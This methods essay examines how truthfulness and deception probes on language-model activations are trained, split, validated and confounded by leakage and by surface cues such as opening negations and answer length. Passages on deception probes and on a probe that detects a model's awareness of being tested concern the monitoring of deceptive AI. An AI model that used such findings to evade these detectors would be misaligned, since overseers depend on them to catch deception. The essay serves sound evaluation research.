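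Tiwari and colleagues drew the same conclusion and left logistic regression out of their main experiments, which test whether the model uses these features. They instead used the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, which is found by regressing the activations on the truth label and on whether the statement is negated, then keeping the coefficients on the truth label. This direction is close to a mean difference with an adjustment for negation. It has no penalty to choose, so it is easy to reproduce. But by the earlier derivation, logistic regression also gives a mean difference when the penalty is infinitely strong. Choosing a mean difference therefore avoids the search over $C$ by settling on one end of its range, which may not be the right choice for the data.

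The difference between accuracy and direction also bears on one of Kumar's conclusions. With only the first principal component, his probes had an AUROC of between 0.61 and 0.80, and at least five components were needed to get above 0.90 for all four models. He takes this as decisive evidence against the hypothesis that deception corresponds to a single direction. However, the full linear probe also scores activations by their position along a single direction, its weight vector, and reaches 0.998 or more. The experiment shows that this direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most. (His tests on other kinds of deception, where the same probes do badly, are better evidence against a universal direction.)

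An unstable direction is a problem when researchers interpret it, compare it with another probe's direction, or apply the probe to statements of a different kind from the training statements. If they only want to classify statements like the training statements, they can choose $C$ on validation data and use whichever of the many good directions they get.

The two-coordinate example shows how the last of these can happen. There, the direction $(1,-1)$ classified every statement correctly because it cancelled formality, while the mean difference was only 67% accurate. Suppose that in a second dataset truth still moves the first coordinate by 1 in either direction, but formality is replaced by another unrelated feature, which adds $-3$, 0 or 3 to the second coordinate only. The mean-difference probe now classifies every statement correctly, because the first coordinate depends only on truth.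 The $(1,-1)$ probe still subtracts the second coordinate, which adds the new feature to its score, and its accuracy falls to 67%. A researcher who chose $\lambda$ using held-out statements from the first dataset would have picked the probe that is less accurate on the second.

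## Splitting the data 50/25/25

A researcher needs to choose $C$ using statements that were not used for fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights can classify its training statements perfectly at many values of $C$. Measuring the chosen probe's performance requires a third set of statements, because picking the best-scoring probe favours one that scored well partly by chance. A 50/25/25 split uses half the data for fitting (the training set), a quarter for choosing $C$ (the validation set) and a quarter for measuring performance (the test set).

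No theorem prescribes a 50/25/25 split, and studies of probes use many other proportions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a similar split, with about 55% of the data for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing. The number of statements in each part matters more than the exact percentages, and keeping related statements in the same part can matter more than either.

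### What each part does

For example, the version of TruthfulQA in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Splitting the questions 50/25/25 puts 395 in the training set, 197 in the validation set and 198 in the test set, so the sets contain 790, 394 and 396 labelled answers.

If a model has 32 layers and the researcher tries five values of $C$, there are 160 combinations, and the researcher fits a probe for each on the 790 training answers. Comparing two token positions as well would double the number of probes to 320.

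The researcher then uses the validation answers to pick one of these probes, say the one with the highest AUROC, and to set its threshold. Finally, the researcher applies this probe, at this threshold, to the 396 test answers and reports the score. If the score is disappointing and the researcher tries other layers, the test answers become validation data, and only new questions can give an unbiased estimate for the next probe.

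One can also refit the probe with the chosen settings on the training and validation parts together before testing. This gives the probe 50% more data, but it also changes the weights, so the threshold from the validation part may no longer fit. If $C$ stays the same, the penalty also becomes weaker.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use their middle part for conformal prediction, a method that turns a probe's score into a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee holds only if the method is calibrated on statements that the probe has not trained on, because the probe's scores are better on training statements than on new ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the three parts and also calibrates its probe's probabilities on the middle one. Ideally, a researcher who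 wants to both choose a layer and calibrate should have a separate part for each.

### How precise the test score is

If a probe has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy on 396 answers this is 2.0 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%.

But two answers to the same question are not independent. If the probe always got both right or both wrong, the 396 answers would count as only 198 independent results, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the interval would run from about 74% to 86%. In general, the variance is $(1+\rho)$ times what it would be if the answers were independent, where $\rho$ is the correlation between getting one answer right and getting the other right.

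This correlation can also be negative. If the probe's score depends heavily on the topic of the question, both answers will tend to get the same label, which is right for one and wrong for the other. At 80% accuracy, $\rho$ can be as low as $-0.25$, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Counting each question once is therefore the cautious choice.

A bootstrap avoids having to guess $\rho$. The researcher draws 198 test questions at random with replacement, takes both answers to each, recalculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resamples questions in this way for a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct.

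Grouping doesn't always make much difference. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested a probe on claims about well-known people. Resampling people gave an AUROC interval of 0.866 to 0.939, and resampling claims gave 0.863 to 0.940. The intervals are close because the 67 claims in the rarer class were about 63 people, so hardly anyone had more than one.

The difference in score between two probes tested on the same answers is more precise than either score alone, because answers that both get right or both get wrong don't affect it. If exactly one probe is right on 10% of the answers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.8 points if each probe had a separate test set of the same size. Both figures treat answers as independent.

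### How much choosing inflates the validation score

Suppose all 160 settings give probes with a true accuracy of 80%, and that chance errors in their validation scores are independent. Each score is then 80% plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The highest of 160 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring probe would score about 85.4% in validation. It would average 80% on the test part, because its luck on the validation data doesn't carry over.

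In practice, the errors are strongly correlated, so the inflation is smaller. All 160 probes classify the same 394 answers, and an answer with a doubtful label will count as an error for most of them. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream have similar activations, and probes that differ only in $C$ tend to agree on most answers. If every pair of scores had a correlation of $r$, the inflation would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r = 0.9$, it would be 1.7 points instead of 5.4.

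The settings also differ in quality. A first-layer probe with 55% accuracy has no realistic chance of being selected, so the number of realistic candidates is well below 160.

Li and colleagues reported a score of this kind in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They trained their attention-head probes on four fifths of their TruthfulQA data and ranked the heads by accuracy on the remaining fifth. The best head, the 18th in the 14th layer, scored 83.3%. This is a reasonable way to rank heads, but 83.3% probably slightly overestimates that head's accuracy on new questions, because it is the highest score among all the heads on the same data used to rank them.

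A validation set this size also can't distinguish settings that perform almost equally well. With a standard error of 1.6 points on the difference, a one-point lead for $C = 1$ over $C = 0.1$ is weak evidence. A common rule is to take the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't show which probe direction is right.

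### What a larger training part gains and costs

An 80/10/10 split would increase the training part from 395 questions to 632, but it would leave only 79 for testing, which would raise the standard error at 80% accuracy to between 3.2 and 4.5 points. The validation part would shrink just as much, so the choice of layer and $C$ would be noisier too.

A simple model gives an idea of the gain. Suppose true and false activations form two Gaussian clouds with the same spread in each of $d$ directions, at a distance that allows the best possible probe 84% accuracy. A mean-difference probe fitted on $n$ answers then has an accuracy of roughly

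$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 100$, going from 790 to 1,264 training answers raises accuracy from 82.7% to 83.2%. With $d = 4096$, it raises accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%.

Real activations are probably closer to the first case, since 20 principal components were nearly enough for Kumar's probes. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that 10 training examples per dataset gave results comparable to 800. That study trained on several datasets together, so the total was larger than 10, but the result still suggests that linear probes can need very little data. If so, moving a quarter of a small dataset from training to testing lowers accuracy only slightly and makes the measurement a good deal more precise.

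With plenty of data, the exact proportions hardly matter. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, split 14,000 multiple-choice questions 60/20/20 to train a small neural network that predicts which answers are correct. They chose the layer using only the validation data. The test set has 2,800 questions, so even if each question counts as only one observation, the standard error at 80% accuracy is under 0.8 points.

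### Other ways to divide the data

The table below applies several designs to the 790 questions. The lower standard error treats the answers as independent, and the higher one counts each question once. Both are rough for cross-validation because the probes share training data.

| Design | Fitting | Choosing | Testing | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/25/25 | 395 | 197 | 198 | 2.0–2.8 points |
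| 60/20/20 | 474 | 158 | 158 | 2.3–3.2 points |
| 80/10/10 | 632 | 79 | 79 | 3.2–4.5 points |
| 70/30 | 553 | none | 237 | 1.8–2.6 points |
| 80/20 | 632 | none | 158 | 2.3–3.2 points |
| Two-fold, 40/10/50 | 316 per fold | 79 per fold | all 790 | 1.0–1.4 points |
| Five-fold nested | 632 per fold, shared with choosing | (see left) | all 790 | 1.0–1.4 points |

A two-way split is better when researchers fix the settings in advance and report every layer, because a validation part would then only waste data. Poulis and colleagues use 70/30 and train every probe with the same learning rate, weight decay and number of steps. Adarsh and colleagues use 80/20. But if researchers quote the best layer's accuracy as the probe's accuracy, they have used the test part to choose the layer, which can inflate the result. This matters less when scores are close to the maximum. Natarajan and colleagues also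 used 80/20 for deception probes that they trained and tested on the same dataset, and AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, which leaves almost no room for inflation.

Two-fold cross-validation is an established alternative to the 50/25/25 split for TruthfulQA. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in using 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 407 for testing. The training and validation questions come from one half of the data and the test questions from the other, and then the halves swap roles. Every question therefore gets tested once, and the results are comparable with earlier papers that used the same division. But each probe trains on only 40% of the questions, and the final score is an average over two different probes.

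Repeating a random split many times shows how much the result depends on how the data are divided. When Yen refitted his probe on 20 different training splits, its AUROC on new claims had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the layer. With a standard deviation near 0.10, a single split could be seriously misleading. Repeating the split is therefore worthwhile on a small dataset, even if one reports only the average.

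The spread over repeated splits captures only part of the uncertainty. *Judging by the Cover* repeated five-fold cross-validation with ten reshuffled partitions, and its AUROC figures had a standard deviation of at most 0.003. The standard error from having only 790 questions is about 0.013 at the AUROC of 0.715, even treating the answers as independent, and more reshuffling of the same questions would not reduce it.

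Nested cross-validation is useful when the dataset is small and settings still need to be chosen. The researcher divides the questions into five folds, sets one aside, and uses a second round of cross-validation within the other four to choose the layer and $C$. The researcher then refits the probe with those settings on all four folds, tests it on the fold set aside, and repeats the procedure until each fold has been used for testing. Every question therefore contributes to the test result without influencing the settings of the probe that scores it. With 160 settings and five inner folds, this takes 4,000 fits and five refits, which is feasible for linear probes because the activations need to be computed only once.

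*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used nested cross-validation on a dataset too small for a 50/25/25 split. For 42 of the 100 prompts, Llama-3.3-70B had mostly asked for clarification instead of answering. The probe had to predict this from the 8,192-dimensional activation at the last token of the prompt, and the inner cross-validation chose the strength of the L2 penalty. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 on. A test set with a quarter of the data would have had only 25 prompts, giving a standard error of about 7 percentage points at that accuracy.

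The disadvantage of nested cross-validation is that it evaluates a procedure rather than a particular probe. The five outer folds produce five probes, possibly on different layers. Results on a fixed test set are easier to interpret if the goal is to inspect one probe direction or give one probe to a user, provided there is enough data for such a set.

### Keeping related statements together

All these calculations assume that the test statements are new to the probe. Randomly splitting individual statements often breaks this assumption, because datasets contain groups of related statements, such as answers to one question, a statement and its negation, several statements about the same entity, or near-copies from one template. If a group is split between the training and test parts, the probe can use what it memorised about the group to classify the test statements.

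Putting related examples on both sides of a split often inflates the score. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, checked for this when evaluating detectors of false answers. In one case, the score was 0.904 with ordinary 80/20 splits and 0.765 when all examples about an entity stayed in the same fold. This 14-point difference is several times larger than any value in the table of standard errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that the same mistake inflated the results of an earlier paper on its model, which had several rows per source item and split them at random. The newer paper splits by question, and its code checks that no question is on both sides.

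The remedy is to assign each group to a single part. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad keep each pair of subject and object in one part, so a statement and its negation stay together. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* also combines statements into longer ones to study conditional probabilities. It combines only statements from the same part, so that no training statement contains a test statement.

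Grouping is difficult when each statement mentions two entities. The cities data has 748 cities, each with a correct country and a wrong one. If all statements about Iraq are kept together, Baghdad must be in the same part as Iraq's other cities, and if Baghdad's false statement places it in China, China's cities must be in that part too. Because there are far fewer countries than cities, these links connect nearly the whole dataset. One solution is to assign countries to parts first and drop every city whose two countries are in different parts, but with a 50/25/25 split by frequency this would leave only about 37% of the cities. Researchers who write the false statements themselves can keep every city by drawing each wrong country from the same part as the correct one.

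Preprocessing can also leak information. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, keep paired prompts on the same side of an 80/20 split and calculate the means and standard deviations for scaling from the training data only. Miao and colleagues also base their scaling on the training data alone. Natarajan and colleagues standardise "across the dataset" before training, which may include test examples. Scaling uses no labels, so the effect is probably small when all parts of the split come from the same source.

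Any step that uses labels is riskier. For example, Bürger and colleagues use a ratio to choose a layer. If a researcher computed this ratio on the whole dataset, the test labels would influence the choice, even if the researcher fitted the probe on training data alone.

### How a probe can score below chance

Leakage can also make a score too low. This happened with the cities data and its negated version in an online discussion of whether language models represent the XOR of two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present. One participant fitted probes on LLaMA-2-13B and, for comparison, on a copy with the weights in each parameter shuffled. The shuffled copy should have contained no usable information about truth, so its probes should have scored about 50%, but some scored clearly below that.

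A probe that scores below chance predicts the opposite of the label more often than not. Overfitting to noise, which the participants first considered as an explanation, would not cause this, because it gives about 50% accuracy on new statements, as with coin-flip labels.

The cause was randomly splitting a balanced dataset. The training data was 80% of each dataset. Suppose there are ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training part happens to contain all five true statements and three false ones, both statements left for testing are false, and a probe that learned to associate India with true statements gets both wrong. The training and test parts come from the same distribution but are not independent, because anything overrepresented in the training part is underrepresented in the test part.

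The effect is strongest for twins. Suppose each city has one true and one false statement and the activations encode only the city. The probe memorises the label it saw for each city. With a random 80/20 split of the statements, the twin of a test statement is in the training part about 80% of the time. The probe then predicts the twin's label, which is always wrong. In the remaining 20% of cases the probe has never seen the city and guesses. Its accuracy is

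$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$$

With the negated versions included, each city has four statements, for example:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| The city of Baghdad is in Iraq. | true |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
| The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq. | false |
| The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true |

A probe that predicts each city's more common training label, and picks at random if there is a tie, classifies about 16% of held-out statements correctly. If all four statements about a city are in the same part of the split, the probe has no training labels for the test cities and its accuracy is 50%, as expected by chance.

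Yen found the same effect on real activations. He trained probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset that pairs each question-answering example with a version whose passage contains a substituted wrong answer. The probe had to detect whether the passage conflicted with what the model learned in training. The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. At layer 8, accuracy was 24.4% when he split the rows at random and 56% when he kept both versions of each example in the same split. The low figure could easily be mistaken for evidence that the layer encodes the concept backwards. Accuracy on a random split is also no basis for choosing a layer, because a layer can score badly by encoding the wording of each example very well.

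Memorising leaked statements raises the score when related statements mostly share a label and lowers it when they come in pairs with opposite labels. In a dataset with both kinds of group, the two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible score is not evidence that the split is free of leakage.

### The shuffled-label control

The shuffled-label control tests the pipeline directly. The researcher shuffles the labels so that they are unrelated to truth, then repeats every step, including scaling, fitting, choosing the layer, $C$ and the threshold, and computing the final score. Over many repetitions, a clean pipeline averages 50% accuracy. An average clearly above or below this means that test information is leaking into the fitting or the selection of settings.

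Suppose a researcher picks the setting, out of 160, that scores best on the test part. With random labels, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points around 50%, so the best would average about 57% if the errors were independent. Correlation between settings would lower this, perhaps to 52%, but an average over 200 shuffles is precise enough to detect even that. If the researcher shuffled the labels only for the final probe, after choosing the layer and $C$, the check would not detect the problem.

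A shuffled-label control can detect leakage only if the shuffle preserves the relation between labels within a group. Suppose some statements appear word for word in both the training and test parts. If every row gets its own random label, the two copies of a statement get unrelated labels, so memorising one doesn't help with the other, and the control averages 50% despite the leakage. Copies should therefore get the same random label. For TruthfulQA, the researcher can toss a coin for each question to decide whether to swap the labels of its two answers, which leaves one labelled true and one labelled false. A row-level split would then tend to give below 50% accuracy, and a split by question would give 50%.

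Repeating the runs with shuffled labels also shows how high a score can get by chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reran the whole nested procedure this way 200 times per layer. From layer 16 on, accuracy with the real labels was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs. The usual estimate of the p-value counts the real run among the shuffled ones, which gives $1/201$, or about 0.005. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Yen used 100 shuffles for one comparison, so no p-value could be below about 0.01, and none could have been significant after correction for testing 21 layers.

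The AUROCs of the random directions used as a control can vary widely when the test data differ from the training data. Yen also applied his NQ-Swap probe to 170 claims in which a language model had either copied an altered year from a biography or restored the original one. At the last layer, 95% of random directions had an AUROC between 0.09 and 0.91. He suggests that small, structured groups of claims differ along many directions in which activations vary a lot, so an arbitrary direction can separate them well, with either group scoring higher. An AUROC of 0.9 would be impressive if random directions stayed within a few points of 0.5, but here it falls within their usual range.

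The shuffled-label control can't detect an artefact. If false answers in a dataset tend to be shorter, shuffling the labels breaks their connection with length as well as with truth. The shuffled runs therefore average 50%, and the real run beats them, whether the probe has learned truth or length. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, and balanced accuracy still reached 0.72. The paper attributes this to the prompts, since the ones that led to clarifying questions were more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity. Beating shuffled labels shows that the activations predict the labels, but here part of the prediction came from the prompts alone.

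### What a random split leaves in place

A random split spreads a dataset's artefacts evenly over all three parts, so a surface cue that predicts the training labels works about equally well on the validation and test sets. Choosing a layer by validation accuracy will also favour one that encodes the cue strongly. More questions or better grouping make the test estimate more reliable, but it still measures performance only on data with the same artefacts.

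*PRISM* (2026) shows the difference between the two problems in an audit of a probe by Abdelnabi and Salem. They had reported 95.1% test accuracy for the probe, which detects whether sentences in a model's reasoning show awareness of being tested. The split had obvious leakage. The training data contained word-for-word copies of 194 of the 685 positive test examples, and for 676 of the 1,370 test examples, it contained the other version of the same prompt.

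The audit then fitted a text-only baseline on the words in each sentence. It scored 96.5% on a reconstruction of the original split, and 96.0% with duplicates removed and partners kept together. Its strongest features were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". Because repairing the split lowered the score by only half a point, the high score came from words that predicted the labels in every part of the data, not from leakage. TruthfulQA has a milder form of this problem. A text-only baseline in *Judging by the Cover* reached 68.9% accuracy without the questions, even though both answers to each question were always in the same fold.

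## Surface cues in truthfulness datasets

A probe can learn to rely on an opening "No" even when the activations also represent truth. Logistic regression gives weight to any feature that helps separate the labels, and on a dataset with a strong artefact, most of the weight may go to the artefact. The probe then does well on test data with the same artefact and badly on data without it.

### Truth and an artefact in one probe

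Suppose two coordinates of the activations carry information about the labels. The first, $t$, represents truth. It averages 0.5 for true statements and $-0.5$ for false ones, a gap of 1. The second, $a$, represents an artefact, such as how strongly an answer denies something. It averages 1 for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, a gap of 2. Within each class, the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1.

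Because the variances are equal and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the best linear probe weights each coordinate by its gap, which gives $z = t + 2a$. For true statements, $z$ averages $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$. The probe is right whenever $z$ is above 0, so its accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{5}}\right) = 86.8\%$$

and by symmetry it is the same for false statements. If the artefact is unrelated to truth in a second dataset, $z$ averages only 0.5 for true statements but varies just as much, and accuracy falls to 58.8%. If the artefact is reversed, so that false statements now have the higher values of $a$, the average is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$ and accuracy is 25.1%.

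| Test data | Best probe ($t + 2a$) | Truth only ($t$) | Artefact only ($a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same artefact as in training | 86.8% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| Artefact uninformative | 58.8% | 69.1% | 50.0% |
| Artefact reversed | 25.1% | 69.1% | 15.9% |

A probe that used only truth would score 69.1% on all three datasets. But a researcher who compared the two probes on held-out data from the first dataset would choose the one that uses the artefact, which is nearly 18 points more accurate there. A random split can't reveal the mistake, because every part contains the same artefact.

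A stronger L2 penalty doesn't help in this example. A very strong penalty aligns the weights with the mean difference, which is also $(1, 2)$, so increasing the penalty shrinks both weights in proportion. In real activations, the two features may have different scales, in which case the penalty does change the direction. If the artefact had half the scale of truth, a strong penalty would give it half the weight of truth per standard deviation, and the probe would score 67.3% where the artefact is uninformative. If it had twice the scale, it would get eight times the weight of truth. Either could happen, because scale doesn't depend on which feature is truth. Even in the half-scale case, validation accuracy with the strong penalty would be only 81.4%, so a researcher who chose $C$ by validation accuracy would choose the weaker penalty.

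### Guessing TruthfulQA without the questions

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA lists one correct answer among several incorrect ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that the list of options often gives the correct one away. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who did the analysis with Mark Kurzeja.)

One trick uses the fact that only one option can be correct. For the question "Can water be turned into wine?", the options include "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" and "Yes, water can be turned into wine". If the first were true, the second would be true too, so the first can't be the only correct answer. The other trick is to pick the odd one out. When a question asks what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake, five of the six options describe something happening to you, and the correct one says that nothing does.

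On a sample of 256 questions, random guessing gives 22.4% accuracy and always picking the odd one out gives 73%. Using whichever of the two tricks leaves fewer options, then guessing among those, gives 79.6% in theory. This may be a slight overestimate because the original version of the first trick had a logical flaw, which Alex Cloud pointed out. In practice, a program that asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the two tricks without seeing the questions got 66.6%. GPT-4 scored 60% at its release when shown the questions.

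Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded to TurnTrout's post with a binary version of TruthfulQA, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They had seen a draft of the post and published their response a day before it. Lin and Evans also co-wrote the original benchmark. Each question in the new version has one correct and one incorrect answer. They chose the incorrect answer by hand to express the misconception the question is about, and kept it similar to the correct one in format and length where possible.

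Evans and colleagues doubted that the tricks had affected earlier results much. Models exploiting the extra options should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all models scored higher on the binary one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing gives 50% on the binary version and less than 25% on the old one.

A probe scores each answer separately, so it cannot use either trick. It can only use properties that are more common in true answers than in false ones across the whole dataset. The binary version was meant to fix the problem for models that see all the options at once. Whether it also works for probes depends on how closely the true and false answers match in style.

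### Six features of the answers

*Judging by the Cover* measures this with a deliberately simple classifier. It reduces each answer to six numbers:

- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- the share of its words that are hedges, such as "might" or "typically"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct.

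The classifier is a logistic regression with $C = 1$, fitted to these standardised numbers for the 1,580 answers. None of the features records what an answer is about. Without the questions, this text-only baseline reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715.

Negation is the most important surface cue. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, so a rule that labels an answer true only if it opens this way would be right about 59.5% of the time. True answers contain 0.52 negation words on average and false ones 0.15. The most extreme case is the word "nothing", which occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. The length cue that Evans and colleagues tried to avoid is small, as true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6.

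Removing features one at a time would make the opening negation look unimportant. Accuracy stays at 68.9% without it because the count of negation words contains almost the same information. Removing both negation features lowers accuracy to 58.2% and AUROC to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature lowers AUROC only to 0.707. Tests of which cues matter should therefore remove related features together.

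### When "No" is the right answer

A preference for "No" is arguably a reasonable thing to learn about truth. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so the correct answer is often a denial, and *Judging by the Cover* itself notes that a negative answer is often appropriate. For example, a truthful person would answer "No" if asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

More generally, some wordings make a statement more likely to be true. A city is in only one country, so a statement that it isn't in some randomly chosen country is nearly always true. Hedged claims are more likely to be true than flat ones for a similar reason. "This may be harmful" is true whenever "This is harmful" is, and in some other cases too.

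These connections make the cue a sensible guess, but they depend on which questions people ask. In a benchmark about surprising truths, such as whether the Earth has more trees than the Milky Way has stars, "No" would usually be the false answer. A probe that detects truth should do about as well on that benchmark as on the old one, while a probe that detects denial would do worse than chance.

The cue also has limited practical value. Even if the correlation is legitimate, a probe that relies on it adds little, because a reader can already see that an answer opens with "No".

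### Pruning the dataset

The same paper proposes a method called Audit-Prune, which removes the pairs of answers that contribute most to the cues. It fits the six-feature classifier and gives each pair $i$ the score

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|$$

where $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight on feature $f$ and $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and the false answer on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset does on average. A pair whose true answer has more negations than its false answer therefore gets a high score, and a pair with the opposite pattern gets nothing for that feature.

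The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, and repeats this until the cross-validated AUROC is at most 0.53. It then restores any removed pairs that don't push the AUROC above this limit. Removing pairs in order of their initial scores, without refitting, never brought the AUROC below 0.583.

On TruthfulQA, 476 of the 790 pairs remained, including 89 that the algorithm had removed and then restored. The six-feature classifier now had 52.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.528 (95% interval 0.503 to 0.557). This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the algorithm chose the pairs to make it small. It also covers only the six features, so other cues in the wording may remain.

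Pruning also changed the mix of subjects. Only 1 of 10 pairs on politics and 6 of 22 on superstitions remained, compared with 78 of 100 in the general misconceptions category and all 11 on errors of location. Superstitions probably lost so many pairs because the truthful answer is so often that nothing happens. Fourteen language models ranked in a similar order on the pruned and full sets (rank correlation 0.915), though rankings on random subsets of the same size agreed slightly better with those on the full set, with an average correlation of 0.961.

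A further experiment tested whether pruning changes what a classifier learns from activations. For each of nine language models and text encoders, it fitted a logistic regression on either the full or the pruned dataset, with each answer represented by one vector from the final layer (usually an average over all tokens). One test set had 131 new pairs of answers with the cues flipped, so that the false answer was longer and had the negations and hedges. The other had 131 pairs that a language model generated with no target style. The score is the share of pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer.

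| Classifier | Flipped cues, full training set | Flipped cues, pruned training set | Natural answers, full training set | Natural answers, pruned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B activations | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B activations | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini activations | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B activations | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
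| Six surface features | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The Llama classifier behaved much like the probe in the two-feature example, scoring well below chance when the cues were reversed. Training on fewer examples doesn't explain its improvement with the pruned data, since classifiers trained on random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 24.2% on the flipped test. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly with the pruned data.

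However, the flipped answers are oddly worded. One false answer, "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", opens with a negation but makes a positive claim. A classifier could fail on such sentences because it relies on negation or because the wording is unusual.

The results on natural answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the standard error with 131 pairs is about 4 points and the activation classifiers did about as well as the six surface features. Scores in the low 60s may therefore largely reflect cues that remain even in text written without attention to style. The models are small and the final layer is rarely the best one for probing, so probes on larger models or other layers might do better.

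### Predicting truthfulness from the question

Questions can also contain cues. In TruthfulQA's binary version, these cues can't predict the label, because every question comes with one true and one false answer. But if a language model answers each question once and the researcher labels the answers, some kinds of questions will mostly get false answers, and a probe could learn to recognise those questions.

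In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) showed that linear probes can predict whether Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, will answer a question truthfully before it starts its answer. They gave Alpaca TruthfulQA questions, labelled its answers with an automatic judge, and trained the probes on activations from before the first word of each answer. They used half the questions for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

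The probe did best on the 17th layer, with a weighted F1 of about 65%. F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of a class that are right) with recall (the share of that class's members that the probe finds), and the weighted version averages the two classes' scores according to class size. Alpaca answered about 39% of a test sample truthfully, so random guesses in the same proportions would have a weighted F1 of about 52%. The improvement in accuracy was also modest, from 61% for always predicting an untruthful answer to at most about 70% for the probe.

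Joshi and colleagues interpret this result as evidence for what they call a persona. Internet text comes from many sources, and those that tend to be truthful may share features such as a formal style. A model could predict this text better by inferring what kind of source wrote it. On this account, Alpaca infers from the question whether a truthful or an untruthful source is likely to answer, and then answers accordingly.

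To show that a model can learn this, they trained small models on arithmetic equations from simulated sources. Some sources usually used the correct meaning of each operator, and others usually didn't. Probes predicted the truthfulness of the model's answers more accurately when the same sources were reliable across all operators than when each source was reliable on different ones. This supports the mechanism, but the simulation labels every equation with its source, while Alpaca would have to infer the source from the wording.

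Their fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to real models. Training Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, whereas training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. However, they note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to deny things. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, human judges rated 59% of answers truthful after this training, up from 54%, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on false answers clearly lowered the figure, to 31%.

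The probe result also has simpler explanations. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, such as that smashing a mirror has some special consequence. If Alpaca tends to accept presuppositions, a probe that detects them can predict its mistakes without any representation of who is speaking. The style of the question may be a similar cue. Joshi and colleagues mention both possibilities, and their definition of a persona is broad enough to include such features.

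Topic could also explain part of the result, since Alpaca may be more reliable on some subjects than on others. When the six largest categories were tested separately, the probe beat random guessing in all but one. Broad topic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though some kinds of question within a category could still be harder than others. A text-only baseline on the questions would help test for this, as would activations from a model that hadn't produced the answers.

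A probe on the last token of Alpaca's answer did only slightly better than one on the question, which is the most important detail for truthfulness probes in general. Someone who had trained only the answer probe might have thought it was evaluating the answer, when a probe could reach most of that performance before Alpaca had answered.

### Answer length in hallucination data

Some hallucination-detection datasets have much stronger surface cues than TruthfulQA. HaluEval pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones (fluent but false or unsupported) that a language model wrote. In its question-answering part, accurate answers average 2.3 words and hallucinated ones 11.2. TurnTrout found that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination gives 93.3% accuracy, whereas GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the task.

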